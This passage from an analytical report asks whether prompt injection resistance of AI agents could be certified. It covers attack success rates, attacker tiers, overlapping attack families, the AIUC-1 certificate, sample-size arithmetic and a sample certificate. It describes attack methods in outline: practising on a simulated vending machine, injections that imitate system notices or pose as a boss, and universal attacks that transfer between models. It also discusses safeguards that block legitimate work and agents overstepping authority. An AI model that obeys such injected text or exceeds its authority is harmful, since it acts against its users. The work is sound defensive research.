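The rise could have happened even if the attackers learned nothing. If each attempt against Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in three scenarios, with 15 attempts for every attacker. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this history succeeded in none.

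The attack success rate also depends on whether the defender retains earlier attempts. In another test, the rate was 57.4% when the defender kept no record of them and 31.5% when it retained the conversation. Two laboratories could therefore both report "15 attempts" but get very different results if only one restarted the agent each time.

Attackers can often get feedback easily while practising, even when it is hard to get from the victim. OpenAI demonstrated this with an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's actions. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering another costly item to sell at that price, and cancelling a customer's order. Limiting attempts on the real machine would have done little to stop an attacker that had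 already learned enough from the copy. Tiers should therefore state the feedback available during practice separately from the number of attempts on the real target.

### Attack families overlap

A rate for each family of attacks is useful only if laboratories agree on where one family ends and the next begins, and text has no obvious boundaries. Earlier image recognition research often limited attackers to small changes in an image, but *Position* (2025) points out that attacks on language models have no comparable limit. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. They also found more than a dozen competing classifications of attacks, based on anything from the attacker's goal to how the text reaches the model.

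Attacks also combine techniques. Among the ready-made attacks from the 13 benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis classified, the typical attack used three techniques from two classes, and only 38% stayed within one class. A gelatin finger belongs to one species, but an injection in which the attacker imitates a system notice, poses as the user's boss and forbids the agent to ask questions belongs to at least three families. If it succeeds, the laboratory can't tell which part was responsible.

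Labelling such text consistently may be less of a problem. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label the attacks, then compared its labels with the ones that one of the two researchers had given 300 examples. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect. People who didn't help design the system might agree less.

Species of biometric spoof have no natural boundaries either, so laboratories work from a list of examples. A prompt injection scheme could likewise publish a list of techniques and treat common combinations as separate families, each with a fixed recipe. PIAtlas already has rules for changing its list. For example, a new class must work in a way that no existing class covers and appear in at least three independent sources.

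Testing families of attacks separately can expose weaknesses that a general attack misses, even if the families are imperfectly defined. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which an adaptive attacker, free to use any technique, had 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash and succeeded in 40% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to imitating turns in the conversation, it succeeded in 64%. A perfect attacker would do at least as well with more techniques available, so the unrestricted attacker must have missed attacks it could have used. Laboratories can reduce this risk by testing one family at a time.

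## Could a prompt injection rate be certified, and what would the certificate be worth?

Companies can already get a certificate for an AI agent that covers prompt injection. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched one, AIUC-1, in 2025. AIUC attacks each agent before certifying it, but its published requirement for these tests does not limit how many attacks may succeed.

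### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing with an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the text of the standard. The requirement on adversarial robustness calls for tests at least every quarter, using methods like prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls. Vendors should also keep records of the tests and assign someone to fix each weakness. Most of the standard's requirements concern other matters, such as data retention and harmful outputs.

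Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited, describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The vendor chooses which agents to certify, and AIUC looks for gaps in their safeguards and paperwork.
2. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agents.
4. The auditor checks the evidence against the standard. AIUC then reviews everything and issues the certificate.

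An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by the certified vendor Fin. ElevenLabs, another vendor, reports that the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk, so AIUC measures something like an attack success rate (ASR). But AIUC-1's adversarial testing requirement has no attacker tiers and no maximum rate. AIUC keeps its detailed evidence rules in a separate registry, which may contain pass criteria.

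The tests are only partly independent. The auditor is a separate company, but AIUC runs the attacks itself after helping the vendor prepare for them. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC also wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies they rated.

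AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives them a reason to be strict, but only about agents they insure and harms their policies cover. The FIDO Alliance's arrangement is cleaner because it leaves the attacks to accredited laboratories.

### What other schemes cover

Other schemes mostly check how a company manages AI. Zeltser explains that ISO 42001, an international standard, covers a company's management system rather than the behaviour of its agents. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, has assessors check whether a company tests its AI systems and measures how well its countermeasures work. A company could do all this diligently and still have an agent that fails often.

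In the United States, NIST is working on standards but doesn't certify agents. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is promoting industry-led standards. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on how to secure AI agents in March 2026. NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and is meant to inform later standards. The draft could provide shared terms for attacker tiers, as ISO/IEC did for biometrics before FIDO set its pass marks.

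The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues that companies will need adversarial tests to show this, because written policies don't show how a system performs under attack. Synack sells such tests, but the point is sound. The Act doesn't set a maximum ASR for prompt injection.

### Which agent does the certificate cover?

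A certificate that includes a rate would first have to define the target of evaluation, which is the exact product and configuration tested. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* names three of the company's products, but a buyer can't tell from a product's name which model it runs or which tools it can use. AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone can't show whether an agent is properly controlled. It lists other factors that matter, including the system prompt, filters, tools, permissions, memory and the points where a human must approve an action.

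AIUC also lists changes that should lead to a new assessment. Most don't need a complete retest, so a scheme could match the test to the change:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New model, or a different fallback model | Everything |
| New tool, permission or source of outside text | All scenarios that involve it |
| Edited system prompt or filter | A sample of attacks and of legitimate tasks |
| Newly published attack method | That method only |
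| New colours or layout in the app | None |

The fourth row has no equivalent in FIDO's rules for phone components, where a certificate stays valid when new attacks appear.

Vendors also need a way to notice when a small edit has a large effect. AIUC-1 suggests a 10% shift in performance as one sign that a change needs formal approval. That threshold is far too coarse for prompt injection. If an agent's ASR rose tenfold from 0.1% to 1%, the share of attacks it resists would fall only from 99.9% to 99%.

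Twelve months is too long for a certificate tied to one model, since Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor after about two months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Three months would be better, and most retests could be automated.

A buyer also can't easily tell whether an online agent is still the one that the laboratory tested. *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a standard, backed by AMD, Intel and Microsoft among others, for verifiable evidence about a running agent. If that evidence included the versions of the model, system prompt and filters, a buyer's software could compare them with the certificate. This comparison wouldn't help users who connect their own tools, because they would be running an agent that nobody had tested.

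AIUC-1 advises vendors to limit what they publish about configurations and performance, since attackers could use it, but a certificate has to disclose some of both. Version numbers would identify a system prompt without revealing its text, though the laboratory should assume that a determined attacker will get the text anyway.

### Keeping the attacks secret

If developers know the attacks in advance, they can train their models to resist those attacks and little else. Attacks on online agents are harder to keep secret than biometric fakes. A laboratory can test a phone without showing the manufacturer its fakes, but when it tests an online agent, it sends every attack to the developer's servers. The developer could then train on them. A contract could forbid this, but the laboratory would have trouble checking, so it should replace each attack after a few uses.

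The developer might also recognise the laboratory's traffic and apply stricter filters to it. Laboratories should therefore test through ordinary customer accounts, without announcing when.

New attacks can change a measured prompt injection rate considerably. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from the July edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, in which attackers had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, when the benchmark had hundreds of new attacks, those chances had risen to 4.8% and 27.0%. Test settings may also have differed, but the new attacks are the most likely reason for the increase. If certification required a rate of at most 3%, Opus 5 would have passed in July and failed in September.

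The two models stayed in the same order, which suggests that changing the attacks affects comparisons less than it affects absolute rates. Every certificate should state the edition of the attack set, and a scheme should retest its best-known products whenever the edition changes.

The attacks also have to be hard enough to defeat some agents but not so hard that they defeat all of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which attackers made 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers built a benchmark from the results, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. That is strong evidence of a shared weakness, but such a test can't help a buyer choose between agents.

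### How many attempts does a limit need?

Suppose a scheme limits the ASR to 1% and wants 95% confidence that a certified agent meets it. If no attack may succeed, the rule of three requires 300 attempts. Allowing a few successes requires more attempts but makes the test fairer to good products. The last column shows how often an agent with a true rate of 0.2%, far better than the limit, would pass:

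| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that the 0.2% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 55% |
| 1 | 475 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 98% |

The test that allows no successful injections would reject nearly half of such agents by bad luck. The manufacturer could retake the test, so a scheme should also publish failed tests or limit how many a product may have.

These numbers apply to independent attempts. Attempts in the same scenario often end the same way, so it is safest to assume that the test needs 300 to 1,050 different scenarios. None of Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 had more than 110 scenarios. If the limit applies to success within 15 attempts, the laboratory has to make up to 15 attempts in each scenario, or up to 15,750 in total for the largest test.

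Computing costs shouldn't prevent this. One public challenge handled 6,000 emailed attacks for $500, or about eight cents each. At that rate, 15,750 attempts would cost around $1,300. Testing agents on longer tasks would cost more. Writing a thousand realistic scenarios and checking that an attack can succeed in each would probably cost more than the computing.

### What 6,000 failed attacks prove

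That challenge also shows how a large sample can be misread. Fernando Irrarázaval invited people to email an assistant he had set up and make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run code from emails or send data elsewhere. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

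By the rule of three, the true success rate is then at most about 0.05% per attempt. If each person's attempts tended to end the same way, there were effectively only 2,000 independent results, and the bound rises to 0.15%. Either bound would be excellent for a certificate.

However, the bound covers only attackers like those who took part. Participants made an average of three attempts each, and nobody knows how many were skilled. Willison cautions that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. Attackers did get through in other tests of the same model, by Jain and colleagues and by Anthropic itself.

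The challenge also had only one goal, and Irrarázaval's instructions addressed it directly. An attacker who wanted the assistant to delete a message or give a misleading summary might have had more success.

Even a true rate of 0.05% might not be low enough. An attacker who sent a million such emails could expect 500 to succeed. Willison seems right that training has made these attacks much harder, and right to still advise against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

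### Counting the work that safeguards block

Irrarázaval's instructions would also have prevented some useful work. A user may want an assistant to act on a colleague's email, for instance by running a script the colleague sent. An agent that never does so is safer but less useful, so a certificate needs to limit how much legitimate work the agent blocks. This should be measured in the same configuration as the attacks.

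The laboratory could measure this by running legitimate tasks with the injection safeguards on and off. If the safeguards stop 10 of 500 tasks, the measured rate is 2%, and the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3.4%. Many of the tasks should contain harmless instructions from other people, such as a manager's request to move a meeting, because a filter is most likely to mistake these for attacks.

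Switching off separate safeguards won't reveal caution that the developer trained into the model, so the certificate should also give the share of all legitimate tasks that the agent completes.

### What a certified agent may do

Android lets strong biometrics approve more than weak ones, and agents could have similar classes. The limits below are illustrative and apply to success within 15 attempts by an attacker in the Practised tier. This is the middle of the three draft tiers and allows up to a week and $100 for preparation.

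| Class | Limit across all attacks | Limit for any family of attacks | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | Read public web pages, with no access to private data |
| 2 | 3% | 10% | Also read private email and make changes the user can undo |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2% | Also write to existing contacts and make small payments |

In every class, the user would have to approve large payments, permanent deletions and messages to strangers.

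Google can enforce Android's classes because its operating system controls access to the protected keys. Agents have no common operating system, so employers and vendors would have to enforce the limits with software outside the model. AIUC-1 already recommends some of these controls. In AIUC's example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, the vendor restricts the agent to approved tools, limits its transactions and can require human approval for sensitive actions. Testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

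### A sample certificate

A certificate for an invented email assistant might read:

> **MailHelper 3.2 is certified as Class 2 from 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027.** The certificate covers model version 4.1 with no fallback, system prompt version 18, and injection filter version 7, switched on. The assistant can read email, write drafts and edit the user's calendar, and the user approves every message and invitation before it leaves. The attacker, at the Practised tier (fourth edition), had up to 15 final attempts per scenario to alter the calendar or to insert private data or false statements into a draft. The test used 600 scenarios, 100 for each of six families of attack. Attacks succeeded in 8 scenarios, or 1.3% (95% upper limit 2.4%), and the most successful family succeeded in 4 of 100 (upper limit 9%). The assistant completed 470 of 500 legitimate tasks, and injection safeguards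 stopped 10 others, or 2% (upper limit 3.4%). Any change to the model, system prompt, filter or tools suspends this certificate until the laboratory has retested the change.

The six families could be the six classes in Damianakis and Psounis's PIAtlas. An independent laboratory would sign the certificate and publish the result for every family.

A buyer would learn much more from this than from a FIDO certificate, but it leaves out a lot. The test didn't include attackers with specially trained models, such as Shade or GPT-Red, or anyone who makes more than 15 attempts. The result doesn't apply if the user connects a web browser to the assistant. It also doesn't measure how often users approve a harmful draft without reading it.

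The certificate also does not cover an agent that oversteps its authority without being attacked. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) puts such cases in a separate category of incident that excludes actions an adversary directed.

### The case against certifying a rate

Critics could accept all these precautions and still argue that a certified rate is a bad idea:

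1. Attackers use whatever works best, so a rate measured over many attacks doesn't describe them.
2. Once someone finds a working attack, anyone can use it against every copy of the agent.
3. An agent lacks the physical barriers that make a 7% spoofing rate tolerable on a phone.
4. A low certified rate is therefore no reason to trust an agent with anything important.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. His argument extends to AI Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. In June, NIST (2026) presented a proof of this kind as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. Schneier also considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, though he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking particular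 cases.

This rules out a certificate of immunity, but it doesn't show how long an attacker needs to find a prompt that works. The certificate can reflect this by naming the tier of attacker effort and reporting the most successful attack family. It can't predict the success rate of an attacker who has already found a reliable attack.

A more serious objection is that attacks are easy to copy. Suppose an attacker finds text that works when MailHelper summarises invoices. If a million people use the assistant and 1% of them summarise an invoice containing that text, the attack reaches 10,000 people. Jain and colleagues found that replayed attacks worked about two-thirds of the time on the model they were developed against. At that rate, about 6,700 of the attacks would succeed, which a reader could not infer from the 1.3% on the certificate. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a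 Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also describes families of "universal" attacks that often worked across different models and scenarios.

Identical copies also help the defender, because the developer of an online agent can update its filter for every user at once, whereas a phone maker can't replace millions of fingerprint sensors. But someone has to notice the attack first, so a scheme should require vendors to report successful attacks and fix them by a deadline. It should also announce suspensions publicly, which FIDO doesn't do.

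The lack of physical barriers also matters, since someone attacking an email assistant needs only its address. Online services impose some limits. In Irrarázaval's challenge, Google suspended the assistant's account because it received too many emails. A real attacker would avoid such limits by sending one email to each of many victims. Spending limits and human approval are better substitutes for physical barriers because they restrict the damage however many attacks succeed.

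The conclusion is right for irreversible actions. A 1% attack success rate doesn't justify letting an agent transfer someone's savings, and a certificate could do harm if it led people to think otherwise. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", where many companies trust the same flawed test. But buyers already give agents access to email and files, and they need some way to choose between products.

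### The case for certifying one

Buyers can't judge an agent's resistance from its general ability. CAISI reports that models in the competition differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that more capable models weren't consistently more secure. Models from the same company can also differ widely. In the July results that Schneier quotes, attackers had a 20.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, which a company might choose for its price.

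CAISI's analysis also suggests that such rankings reflect more than the choice of attacks. Attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but attacks developed against the less robust models were not particularly likely to work on the more robust ones. If the models simply had different weaknesses, attacks should transfer about equally in both directions. The ranking can still change with the attacker, as it did when the stronger version of Shade beat Opus 5 more often than it beat Fable 5.1. Buyers should therefore compare products within one tier.

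A shared certificate would also save work. In February, VentureBeat advised companies to ask every vendor for success rates in each kind of environment and to commission independent attacks before using an agent. A large bank can afford this, but a small business can't. Both could use one published test, which would be more reliable than a collection of vendors' own figures.

Developers would also have a target. A vendor whose product blocks too many legitimate tasks or fails against one family of attacks would know what to fix, and customers could see whether the next version was better. The limits would have to fall as products improved, unlike Android's 7% limit.

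Anthropic and OpenAI already publish results on Gray Swan's benchmark, so much of the groundwork for certification exists. An outside laboratory could start by running that benchmark on both companies' agents under the same settings, along with a set of legitimate tasks. These first tests would cover only copied attacks, but they would let buyers compare the agents fairly while the laboratory developed tests for stronger attackers.
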